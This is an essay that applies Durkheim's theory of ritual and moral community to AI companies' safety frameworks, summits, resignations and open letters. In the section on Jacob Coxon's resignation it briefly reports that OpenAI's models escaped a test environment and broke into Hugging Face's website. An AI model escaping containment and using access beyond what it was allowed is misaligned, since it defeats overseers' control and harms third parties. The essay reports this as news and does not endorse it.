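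The companies are closer to agreement on biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that a person with basic technical training could make a known weapon with a model's help. OpenAI compares that help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Many frameworks instead compare a new model with existing AI systems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises this approach because the standard loosens with every release. Anterola and colleagues found automated AI research the most promising area for a common threshold. They propose asking whether a model has pushed AI progress above its earlier trend, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since disagreed about how to measure progress.

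Durkheim expected collective representations to be stable because no member can change them alone, but AI companies often change their thresholds alone. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic has issued five new versions of its policy since version 2.2, which METR used in its comparison, and the latest is version 3.4. Some of the changes may be improvements, but a category that one company can redefine several times in a year belongs to that company. The general idea of a threshold has been more stable, so it has a better claim to be a collective representation.

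### From text to conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) can be used to compare what companies have signed with what they do. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3, and 2.0 is a C.

| Company | Signed Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall score |
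|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

The four highest-scoring companies had all signed at Seoul and published a framework. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because framework quality is one of the six areas scored and signing counts towards another. The exceptions are more informative. xAI had signed and published but scored below Alibaba Cloud, which had done neither. Mistral had signed but published no framework, and it came last.

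The panel's reasons mostly concern the link between policies and decisions. xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision, so its thresholds are "effectively non-binding". OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on competitors.

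The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, so it is not a neutral observer. Its index relied largely on public information, and four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, so a company that does careful work in private would score badly. The institute also treats company statements as true, which errs in the companies' favour. These limits do not easily explain the specific findings about who can overrule whom.

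Security for model weights is harder to interpret. Nearly every policy includes a commitment to it, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did worst on securing weights and best on labelling AI-made content. Companies may have neglected security because it is more expensive. But they seldom publish details of their security, for good reason, so an outsider could easily mistake secrecy for neglect.

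### Two rival explanations

Sociologists have other explanations for why organisations with similar documents behave differently. In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal policies because society expects respectable organisations to have them. The policies bring legitimacy and resources, but following them closely would interfere with daily work. Organisations therefore keep their policies separate from their daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They avoid close inspection, and people inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

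Much of the panel's evidence fits the decoupling account, under which a framework could spread through the whole industry without anyone believing in it. Thresholds are rarely numerical, almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests, and executives keep the final decision. But decoupling is a matter of degree. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had put most of their policies' safeguards into operation, and OpenAI earned credit for broad testing. Four of the companies also agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum reported in February 2026 that its members had done so, but did not say which companies had shared what.

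In 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field become so alike: pressure from governments and others they depend on, copying of successful organisations when nobody is sure what works, and professionals who trained together and take the same ideas wherever they work. AI companies show signs of all three. Companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, after the Seoul signatories had promised to produce them by a summit that February. Several published fuller versions as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The Chinese commitments look like copying with official encouragement.

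Outside pressure explains the recent pattern better than shared conviction does. As the deadlines approached, the leading companies expanded their documents while loosening their most burdensome promise. People who shared a commitment to that promise would have been more likely to defend it. DiMaggio and Powell's point about professionals fits Durkheim's theory better, because it describes a group whose members share ideas and feel bound by them. It suggests looking for collective representations among the researchers rather than among the companies that employ them.

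### The research community

The main study of these researchers is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues argue there that community-building and research reinforce each other and sustain the AI safety community. The community's founding ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. The study opens with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, in a student group, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. The same ideas have guided her reading, her choice of career and her view of what she is building.

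Ahmed and colleagues write that this community "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". This is close to Durkheim's idea of a collective representation, since a member who calls a capability dangerous is both describing it and saying that somebody ought to act. They also found that the community's members were spread across companies, universities and policy organisations, which would explain how one set of terms reached so many policies. Much of what the members think is never written down. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts, conducted because many of the field's ideas existed only "in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces".

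A community can also share ideas without checking them well. Keivan Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* examines ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue acceptable aims. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, although nine discussed remaining risks. Navaie coded the papers alone. Because the sample is tiny, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%, but they are probably still uncommon in the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual world outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths.

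This community also does not include everyone who studies AI's harms. Researchers in AI ethics concentrate on present problems such as bias, unfairness and lack of accountability, and many of them think that talk of extinction distracts from these. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how far AI safety and AI ethics have separated. From 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they picked out 6,442 on safety or ethics, using keywords and then a language model. They classified authors by the keywords in their papers and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper.

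Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, significantly more than when the labels were shuffled at random. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with an expected 21.5%. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. Roytburg and Miller regard this as a sign of fragility, but the figure with shuffled labels was 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general.

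The two fields are only partly separate. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had published work with keywords from both. The study also leaves out preprints and company reports, where AI developers publish much of their safety research. People can also share ideas without writing papers together. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) reject the division into two camps altogether. They find disagreement within each camp and much common ground between them, including the beliefs that competition causes harm and that technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously. They also point out that the word "safety" is disputed, because using it only for extinction implies that a biased police system is not a safety matter for the people it affects.

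### Whose ideas they are

The leaders of AI companies describe the danger in less similar ways than one would expect if the ideas belonged to the companies. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, but the public remarks that the Future of Life Institute collected differ widely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%. Arthur Mensch of Mistral calls such warnings "distraction tactics", and in 2024 he dismissed the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks, saying "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God". Leaders within one company can differ too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants the world to take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, while Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said in 2025 that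 "The biggest risk could be missing out".

Some convictions are instead shared by people at different companies. In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. The chief executive of Z.ai signed, although his company has no published framework. Fifteen employees are too few to represent whole workforces, and their signatures do not show whether staff put such convictions before their employer.

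The shared ideas about thresholds and catastrophe therefore most likely belong to the research community. It developed many of these ideas outside the companies, and its members now work in several of the companies and seem to give the ideas moral weight. The companies have adopted the community's vocabulary with varying sincerity, and the people who decide on releases need not be part of the community.

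The leading companies share one idea, that safety depends on what their rivals do. Anthropic calls this "a collective action problem". Google DeepMind warns in its framework that its measures will protect society only if other developers take similar ones, and OpenAI considers other developers' behaviour when it judges how much risk a model adds. The companies are probably right, but the idea gives each of them a reason to wait for the others.

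## How gatherings renew commitment, and whether they cause cohesion

Durkheim thought that everyday life weakens shared beliefs and that gatherings restore them. He would therefore have expected people who rarely met to become less committed to a shared idea, however useful it was.

### Assembly and dispersal

Durkheim begins with central Australian families, who hunted and gathered in small groups for much of the year. He imagined this life as dull, with everyone intent on catching as much game as possible. Then a clan or part of a tribe came together for days or even months. Being close together excited people, and because they could see and hear what the others felt, each person's emotion strengthened everyone else's. Durkheim called this shared excitement collective effervescence. A crowd can express a feeling together only by keeping time, so their shouts and gestures became rhythmic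 and turned into song and dance.

One of his examples is a ceremony that the Warramunga people held for Wollunqua, a mythical snake. Half of the tribe built a mound of wet sand and drew the snake on it in red down. Men from the other half sang through the night and circled the mound on their knees, swaying and crying out in unison. At dawn they tore the mound to pieces with boomerangs, spears and clubs.

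A man in this state feels that an outside power has taken hold of him, and he attributes that power to the clan's emblem. The emblem, carved on rocks and ritual objects, remains after the meeting and reminds him of what he felt. He returns to ordinary life with a renewed sense of obligation. But private interests weaken that feeling, and it would eventually fade if the group never met again. Durkheim saw the same need in modern political, economic and religious parties, which hold regular conventions so that their followers can renew a common faith.

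Effervescence can also weaken restraint. Durkheim reported that people at the height of a ceremony broke rules they normally enforced severely, including the rule against incest, and he attributed both the heroism and the killings of the French Revolution to the same force. An assembly of AI developers would therefore strengthen safety norms only if the participants were excited about safety. Excitement at a product launch could well leave them more committed to building faster.

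### Celebration and mourning

In Durkheim's account, every religion has prohibitions that keep people away from sacred things and positive rites that bring people into contact with them. In the Intichiuma ceremony, an Arunta clan first performed rites to make its totem species multiply. The prohibitions around the species then became stricter, and finally the clan prepared and ate some of it in a ritual meal. Durkheim regarded this as a communion that benefits both sides, because worshippers draw strength from their sacred beings, and those beings exist only as long as people keep thinking about them.

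Other positive rites imitate the totem or commemorate the group's past. In one imitative rite, the chief of a black cockatoo clan copied the bird's cry all night, and his son took over whenever he was exhausted. In commemorative rites, people acted out the deeds of their ancestors. Durkheim thought such performances had no effect on the number of cockatoos but made the performers more conscious of belonging together.

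Durkheim used the word "piacular" for rites that respond to a death, drought or other calamity. He considered mourning a duty that the group imposes, not just an expression of private grief, and it sometimes requires harsh fasts or injuries. Piacular rites also produce effervescence, because participants share an emotion, even though that emotion is sadness. By grieving together, members confirm that the group has survived its loss.

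The AI industry's joint gatherings mostly resemble the positive rites, since companies use them to announce principles and make pledges. A piacular rite would require the companies to treat an accident as a loss of their own. Their commercial interests discourage this, because when one developer's model causes harm, its rivals can gain by blaming that developer. How the companies behave after the first major accident may therefore reveal more about whether they form a moral community than their joint declarations do.

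### Collins's conditions

The American sociologist Randall Collins extended Durkheim's account to gatherings as small as a conversation. He gives four conditions for a successful ritual. People must be physically together, and a barrier must separate them from outsiders, so that everyone knows who is taking part. Participants must also focus on the same thing, know that the others are doing so, and share a mood. The shared focus and the mood strengthen each other.

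*Emotional processes, collective behavior, and social movements* (Pizarro, Zumeta and colleagues, 2022) summarises the effects Collins expects. The group's symbols and ideals gain new respect, and individuals leave with a confidence he calls emotional energy and a feeling that they are doing what is right. Collins's theory is more useful than Durkheim's for judging AI meetings because it also predicts which ones will fail. For example, a meeting where delegates watch a speech by video while answering their email meets few of the conditions.

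### Measuring effervescence

Every year, people in the Spanish village of San Pedro Manrique walk across hot coals in front of an audience. Konvalinka and colleagues (2011) looked for physical signs of shared emotion at the event by putting heart monitors on 12 fire-walkers, 9 of their friends and relatives, and 17 spectators who knew none of the walkers (National Geographic, 2011). The heart rates of the friends and relatives followed similar patterns to those of the walkers, but the strangers' did not.

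*Groups and Emotional Arousal Mediate Neural Synchrony and Perceived Ritual Efficacy* criticises this study for testing people only in a group. Heart rates might match because everyone is reacting to the same events at the same moment, which would also happen if each person watched alone. This does not explain why strangers responded differently from relatives, since both saw the same events. But that difference came from ties that existed before the ritual. The study is therefore good evidence that relationships affect how people experience a ritual, but it provides little evidence about whether rituals create relationships.

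Xygalatas and colleagues (2013) used a stronger design at Thaipusam, a Hindu festival in Mauritius. The 86 participants took part in two rituals, one involving singing and prayer and the other body piercing and other painful acts. The researchers tested each person's generosity after one of the two rituals, chosen at random, and people gave more after the painful one. Because the choice was random, prior devotion is unlikely to explain the difference. The study did not establish how long the generosity lasted, and pain was only one of several differences between the rituals. Xygalatas has also pointed out that people who invest more in such rituals gain social recognition, so they may have selfish reasons for taking part.

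Technology conferences are unlikely to adopt painful ordeals, but milder methods may work too. A 2018 experiment, *Synchrony and Physiological Arousal Increase Cohesion and Cooperation in Large Naturalistic Groups*, reports the result in its title. It also notes that in earlier experiments people who moved in time with one another became more helpful and cooperative, at least when there was no conflict between groups. That qualification matters here because competing companies are in conflict most of the time.

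Pizarro and colleagues combined 50 studies, with 182,738 participants, covering events such as protests, pilgrimages, football tournaments and music festivals. The studies measured effervescence, meaning how intensely people had shared in the emotion of an event. On average, effervescence had a correlation of 0.37 with commitment to the group and 0.46 with the belief that the group could achieve its aims, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Its correlation with individual self-esteem was weak, at 0.15. Correlations were about as strong for demonstrations as for religious events, which gives some hope that secular gatherings can work.

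The highest correlation, 0.69, was with a feeling of being fused with the group. This partly reflects overlap between the measures, since one common measure of effervescence includes feeling that "we were one", and the measure of fusion includes agreeing that "I am one with my group". The correlation with commitment is less affected by this overlap, but it compares people who felt more effervescence at an event with people who felt less, rather than comparing those who attended with similar people who stayed at home.

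Pizarro and colleagues think that effervescence is a cause, partly because studies that followed people over time found relationships of similar strength. In *Explaining effervescence*, Hopkins, Reicher and colleagues (2015) suggest instead that a sense of unity comes first and produces the emotion. They surveyed 416 pilgrims at a month-long Hindu festival in north India. Pilgrims who thought that the crowd shared an identity felt closer to the others and better able to live out that identity, and these feelings went with more intense joy. A single survey cannot show which comes first, and both accounts could be true. If Hopkins and colleagues are right, a summit could strengthen a shared identity that AI developers brought with them, but might do little for rivals who arrived without one.

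### Costly rules in communes

Communes provide a better test of whether commitment lasts. Members share the work and its products, so anyone who takes a full share but does little work gains at the others' expense, and the commune collapses if enough people do this. Frontier developers have a similar problem with safety, because each would gain by leaving the precautions to the others.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected historical data on 83 nineteenth-century American communes and compared the restrictions and ritual duties each commune imposed with how long it survived. They wanted to test the costly signalling theory of religion, according to which burdensome rules help a group by keeping out people who do not intend to contribute.

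Suppose a commune bans alcohol and requires long hours of prayer, and membership is worth 10 to anyone who joins. A believer, who values the prayer, might put the burden of these rules at 4 and join. Someone who only wants free meals might put it at 12 and stay away. If lighter rules reduced the freeloader's burden to 6, he would join too, and members could no longer infer anyone's intentions from the fact that they kept the rules. Heavy rules give members a reason to trust one another, because they have all accepted a burden that a freeloader would refuse.

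In Durkheim's account of self-denial, hardship changes people, whereas in the signalling theory it can simply reveal how committed they already were. Both predict that more demanding communes last longer.

Sosis and Bressler found that religious communes that demanded more of their members tended to survive longer, but they found no such relationship among secular communes. If demanding more were enough to make a commune last, strict secular communes should also have outlasted lenient ones, so the theory in its simplest form is at best incomplete.

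One explanation is that people judge a secular rule by its results. If a commune bans alcohol to make its members work better, they can check whether the ban works and drop it if it doesn't. A member who believes that God forbids alcohol can't test the ban this way. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) summarises a related argument by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. Religious communes, they argued, promise their main reward in the next life, so nobody can see them fail to deliver it, while members of secular communes expect to be better off in this life.

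AI safety norms are secular. Developers justify them by the harm they prevent, but a company that delays a model cannot count the deaths it avoided, although it can count the sales it lost. If AI companies resemble secular communes, demanding more sacrifice for a safety norm will not make them more committed to it, and may give them more reason to abandon it. Anthropic's promise to pause may be an example.

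The correlation Sosis and Bressler found may exist because communes that lasted longer had more time to add rules and leave records of them. The secular communes might also have demanded too little for any benefit to appear. Survival is a less suitable measure for companies, because an AI company can drop a safety norm and still do very well, while a commune that loses its members' commitment tends to fall apart.

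Research on modern communes gives less support to the idea that religion helps them survive. Many earlier studies found that religious communes had a large advantage. In one study of 143 communes between 1776 and 1900, 63% of the religious communes lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. Bader and colleagues followed 454 modern communes from 1995 to 2000, during which 85 disbanded. In that study, 86% of the religious communes survived, compared with 78% of the others. But when the researchers accounted for other differences, only a commune's age, its size and whether it owned its land clearly predicted survival. Owning the land multiplied the odds of survival by about two and a half. Red Mountain, a commune in California, for example, closed after four years because somebody sold the land it stood on.

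Bader and colleagues also looked at shared meals, partly because eating together might work as a bonding ritual. Neither the frequency of shared meals nor charging a fee to join had a statistically significant effect on a group's survival. The result on meals is the most direct evidence here against Durkheim's claim that regular assembly keeps a group going.

However, missing data reduced the final analysis to 233 communes. Religious communes had about one and a half times the odds of survival of other communes, and communes with a joining fee had about twice the odds of those without one, but these estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Bader and colleagues also did not test whether requiring sacrifices from members helped religious communes more than secular ones, so their results do not contradict the central finding of Sosis and Bressler. The study does suggest that material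 security matters as much as conviction. For an AI developer, the equivalent of owning the land is probably having enough money and chips to survive a period of restraint.

### Is ritual the cause?

Evans-Pritchard objected that Durkheim had derived religion from the excitement of individuals in a crowd, a kind of psychological explanation that Durkheim rejected elsewhere. He also thought the argument was circular, because rites produce effervescence, which produces beliefs, which lead people to perform the rites. The circularity is a serious objection to Durkheim's account of how religion began, but it matters much less for how commitment lasts, since belief can bring people to a meeting that then strengthens their belief.

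Evans-Pritchard also objected that the clan was not the group that most needed to cooperate, since Australians lived and hunted in bands, which belonged to tribes. If rites exist to keep groups united, the bands and tribes should have been holding them. Durkheim's answer was that the clan needed rites more because it had no chief or territory to hold it together. But that answer lets the theory explain rites in almost any group, strong or weak. Stanner found it difficult to apply the words "sacred" and "profane" to Aboriginal life, which is a further problem because Durkheim's cycle starts with a dull, profane season of hunting. Durkheim may have exaggerated the contrast between the seasons to suit his theory.

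Other critics accept that religion can make people behave better but attribute this to belief in gods rather than to ritual. Stark argued in *Gods, Rituals, and the Moral Order* (2001) that ritual has little moral effect by itself. In surveys from many countries, he found that religion went with stricter moral views only where people believed in gods who care about human conduct. Purzycki and colleagues (2016) studied 591 people in eight communities around the world, including hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Participants divided coins between distant strangers of the same religion and either themselves or their neighbours, in a game that let them cheat undetected. Those who believed more strongly that their god knew about and punished wrongdoing gave the strangers more.

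Durkheim could reply that gods depend on assemblies, because people stop believing in a god whom nobody worships. That may be true, but he would then be conceding that the content of the belief matters. The experiment in Mauritius supports a better reply. Everybody in it attended the same festival, and the ritual that came before the test was determined at random, so differences in belief cannot easily explain why people gave more after the painful one. Stark and Purzycki's team, by contrast, compared people whose beliefs already differed, and who may have differed in other ways as well. Ritual probably has some effect of its own, at least for a short time.

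If belief in watchful gods accounts for much of the cooperation in religious groups, though, AI developers may gain more from inspections than from conferences. An inspector can see some of what a company does when its rivals are not looking, whatever the company believes.

### AI summits as assemblies

Governments have held four main AI summits: at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Ministers, company executives, researchers and campaigners attend. The interval between summits has grown from about six months to a year, while the leading companies now release new models every few weeks or months. In Durkheim's terms, commitment has more time to fade between assemblies, and the everyday business that wears it down has intensified.

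The first summit came closest to meeting Collins's conditions. Britain invited a fairly small group to one place to discuss one subject, the dangers of the most capable models, which worried many of the guests. At Seoul, national leaders met by video. The later summits were larger and also dealt with investment, jobs and access to the technology. The official names changed accordingly, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

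The summits have had some effect, since the Seoul commitments gave companies a deadline for publishing safety frameworks. But a company might meet the deadline only to avoid the embarrassment of arriving at the next summit without a framework.

A company that attends a summit gives up only some travel money and a few days of its executives' time, and in return it gets publicity and access to ministers. In the commune example, this would be like a rule with a burden of 1 for believers and freeloaders alike, so observers could not tell them apart by whether they kept it. A summit would better distinguish committed companies from indifferent ones if it required something an indifferent company would refuse to do, such as disclosing its failed safety tests to the other participants.

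Researchers from rival companies meet more often than their chief executives do, at annual machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and at smaller safety workshops. They present work to one another, argue about it and go out to dinner, and these meetings probably do more than the summits to sustain the research community's shared ideas. Companies also recruit at conferences, so attendance is again weak evidence of commitment.

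People who work at AI companies spend far more time with their own colleagues than with anyone from a rival, and they celebrate launches together under their own company's name and logo. This is true even at the companies whose chiefs agreed in September 2026 to slow down. If Durkheim was right about assemblies, these gatherings do more than any others to shape what employees feel they owe and to whom, and employees usually gather to celebrate a new model. A company that wanted these gatherings to support restraint could honour the people who delayed a release as publicly as the people who shipped one.

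## Who belongs to the community and who can punish a breach

Durkheim thought that punishment renews a shared feeling after someone breaks a rule, as gatherings do when things are going well. He developed this idea in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), almost twenty years before his book on religion.

### Durkheim on punishment

Durkheim wrote that punishment is "above all intended to have its effect upon honest people", meaning those who had kept the rule and had no plans to break it. He thought it was not very good at reforming offenders or frightening anyone who might copy them, which are the purposes people usually give for it.

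Durkheim held that an act is criminal because it offends strong and widespread feelings, and that the same act would not be a crime in a society without those feelings. He called a society's shared beliefs and feelings its *conscience collective*, or collective conscience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as existing only through individuals but being more than their sum. An unpunished breach weakens these feelings because people may wonder whether anyone else still shares them. Durkheim's example was a small town after a scandal, where neighbours stop in the street and visit one another to talk about it until their separate irritations become a single public anger. Punishment gives that anger an official form and assures law-abiding people that the rule still stands.

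Durkheim distinguished this repressive punishment from restitutory sanctions, which only put things back as they were. If a supplier delivers chips late, a court may order it to pay for the delay, but nobody considers it disgraced. Most disputes between AI companies are of this kind. If a safety norm bound them as a moral community, breaking it would have to bring disgrace as well as any order to pay compensation.

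Economists would object that penalties work mainly by making offences unprofitable. Condemnation can also divide people. Dreyfus's conviction may have united the army's defenders, but it set much of France against them. So condemnation probably strengthens a rule only among people who already believe in it and accept the verdict.

Durkheim's 1912 definition of a Church does not mention punishment, but together with his earlier book, it suggests what a Church would need to punish a breach. It would have to know who its members were, because an outsider who ignores the rule has not betrayed anyone. Members would need a recognised way of deciding that a breach had occurred, or they would argue about the verdict instead of reaffirming the rule. The offender would also have to lose something, or everyone would see that members could break the rule without consequence.

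### Companies, executives and researchers

Companies are the easiest members to list, because they sign commitments in their own names. They are also the easiest to punish, since they can lose money, contracts and staff. But a company can't feel offended by a breach, whereas its chief executive can, and also has the power to stop a release. Chief executives are few enough that they could easily watch one another's public conduct, but their motives are hard to trust when they condemn a rival.

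Researchers are the best candidates for membership on Durkheim's terms. Many of them share moral convictions as well as a vocabulary, and they take both with them when they change employers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and John Schulman worked at both companies before he became chief scientist of a third, Thinking Machines. A researcher who makes such a move is a little like a Catholic who joins another parish but remains in the same Church.

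If employees form a moral community that crosses company lines, they should hold every company, including their own employer, to the same standard. Their colleagues should recognise and back their judgements, even when that is awkward.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years training AI models. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he began at OpenAI and moved in 2026 to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry, saying that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

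*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not accuse either of faking it. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make this decision alone.

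Coxon judged both companies by the same standard, as the theory predicts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so he was speaking against its commercial interest and probably his own.

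Other parts of the episode fit the theory less well. In an earlier report by Fortune, Coxon says that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, the two workforces do not share the same conviction. Coxon and Hubinger also held much the same belief, yet one left and the other stayed. A Church could say which of them had kept its rule, but AI researchers have not agreed on whether to go on working at the frontier, which is perhaps the most important moral question they face.

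The main penalty also fell on the person who objected. Coxon gave up his career in the industry, while Anthropic lost one researcher. The State of AI describes the safety resignation as a familiar genre that goes from a thread to a warning to a shrug from the industry. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, had resigned in February with a letter in which he wrote that the world was in peril. If Durkheim was right about unpunished breaches, resignations that the industry regularly shrugs off could weaken the norm they are meant to defend.

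Coxon's resignation drew a stronger response. Four days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. But Anthropic had made a similar call in June, and Altman had raised the idea in July. OpenAI had also disclosed during the summer that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The resignation may have hastened the chief executives' statements, but it was probably not their only cause.

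Anthropic also defended itself. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. The company pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, from which, seven months earlier, it had removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Without a recognised judge, the accused can dispute even whom an accusation is about. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an example in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). In a television interview that month, Amodei said Coxon had not been concerned primarily with Anthropic, an account Coxon disavowed almost immediately.

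### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported the early number of signatories in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the total later reached 1,171. The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development across the whole frontier.

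The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. The letter asks for much less than the ban on superintelligence that fifteen employees backed in 2025, but it is much better evidence that concern about the pace of AI is shared across companies and by people with real authority.

Schulman said he signed partly because the letter helps to establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that people know something, know that the others know it, and so on. Durkheim thought punishment has a similar effect on honest people, who learn from it that others care about the rule too.

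But in the letter, the signatories condemn nobody, name no breach, and do not promise to slow down or refuse any work. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, so their signatures show little willingness to defy their employer. The signatories also appealed to the US government instead of making demands on their companies, perhaps because they doubted that employees could enforce a slowdown. Schulman went further and wrote that the companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

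### Recruitment as pressure

Researchers can also put pressure on companies by choosing where to work. In an essay quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei writes that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

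This sanction needs no organisation, and it deprives companies of recruits they badly want. However, the evidence for it is the recollection of a chief executive whose company gained the recruits. Mowshowitz points out that candidates may cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they rejected about how much it matters.

Recruitment also rewards a company for being better than its rivals, whether or not it is good enough. Coxon had moved to the company he thought more cautious, which is how this pressure is supposed to work. When Anthropic disappointed him too, he had no better developer to go to, and no rival gained from his departure. The pressure is therefore likely to spread practices that companies can adopt while they continue to race, such as publishing more test results, but it would do little to make any of them stop racing.

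### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's attempt to amass power.

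The signatories rarely agree about AI, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Campaigners from PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

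One of the three charges in the organisers' announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), was that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage. The company does use AI heavily to build AI. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, had complained in October that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI development tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply to Calvin and summarises it as treating this work as ordinary business that predated the call to slow down. That may be so, but the critics object to the work even if it is routine.

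The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic did weaken that pledge, but it announced and explained the change, so "quietly" is a poor description.

The charge about lobbying is harder to settle. In October a draft federal bill written by Anthropic became public, and critics objected that it would override much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) criticises in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft turned ideas the company had already published into legislative language and left out some things Anthropic wanted. Amodei says that Anthropic supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He has since written that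 states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

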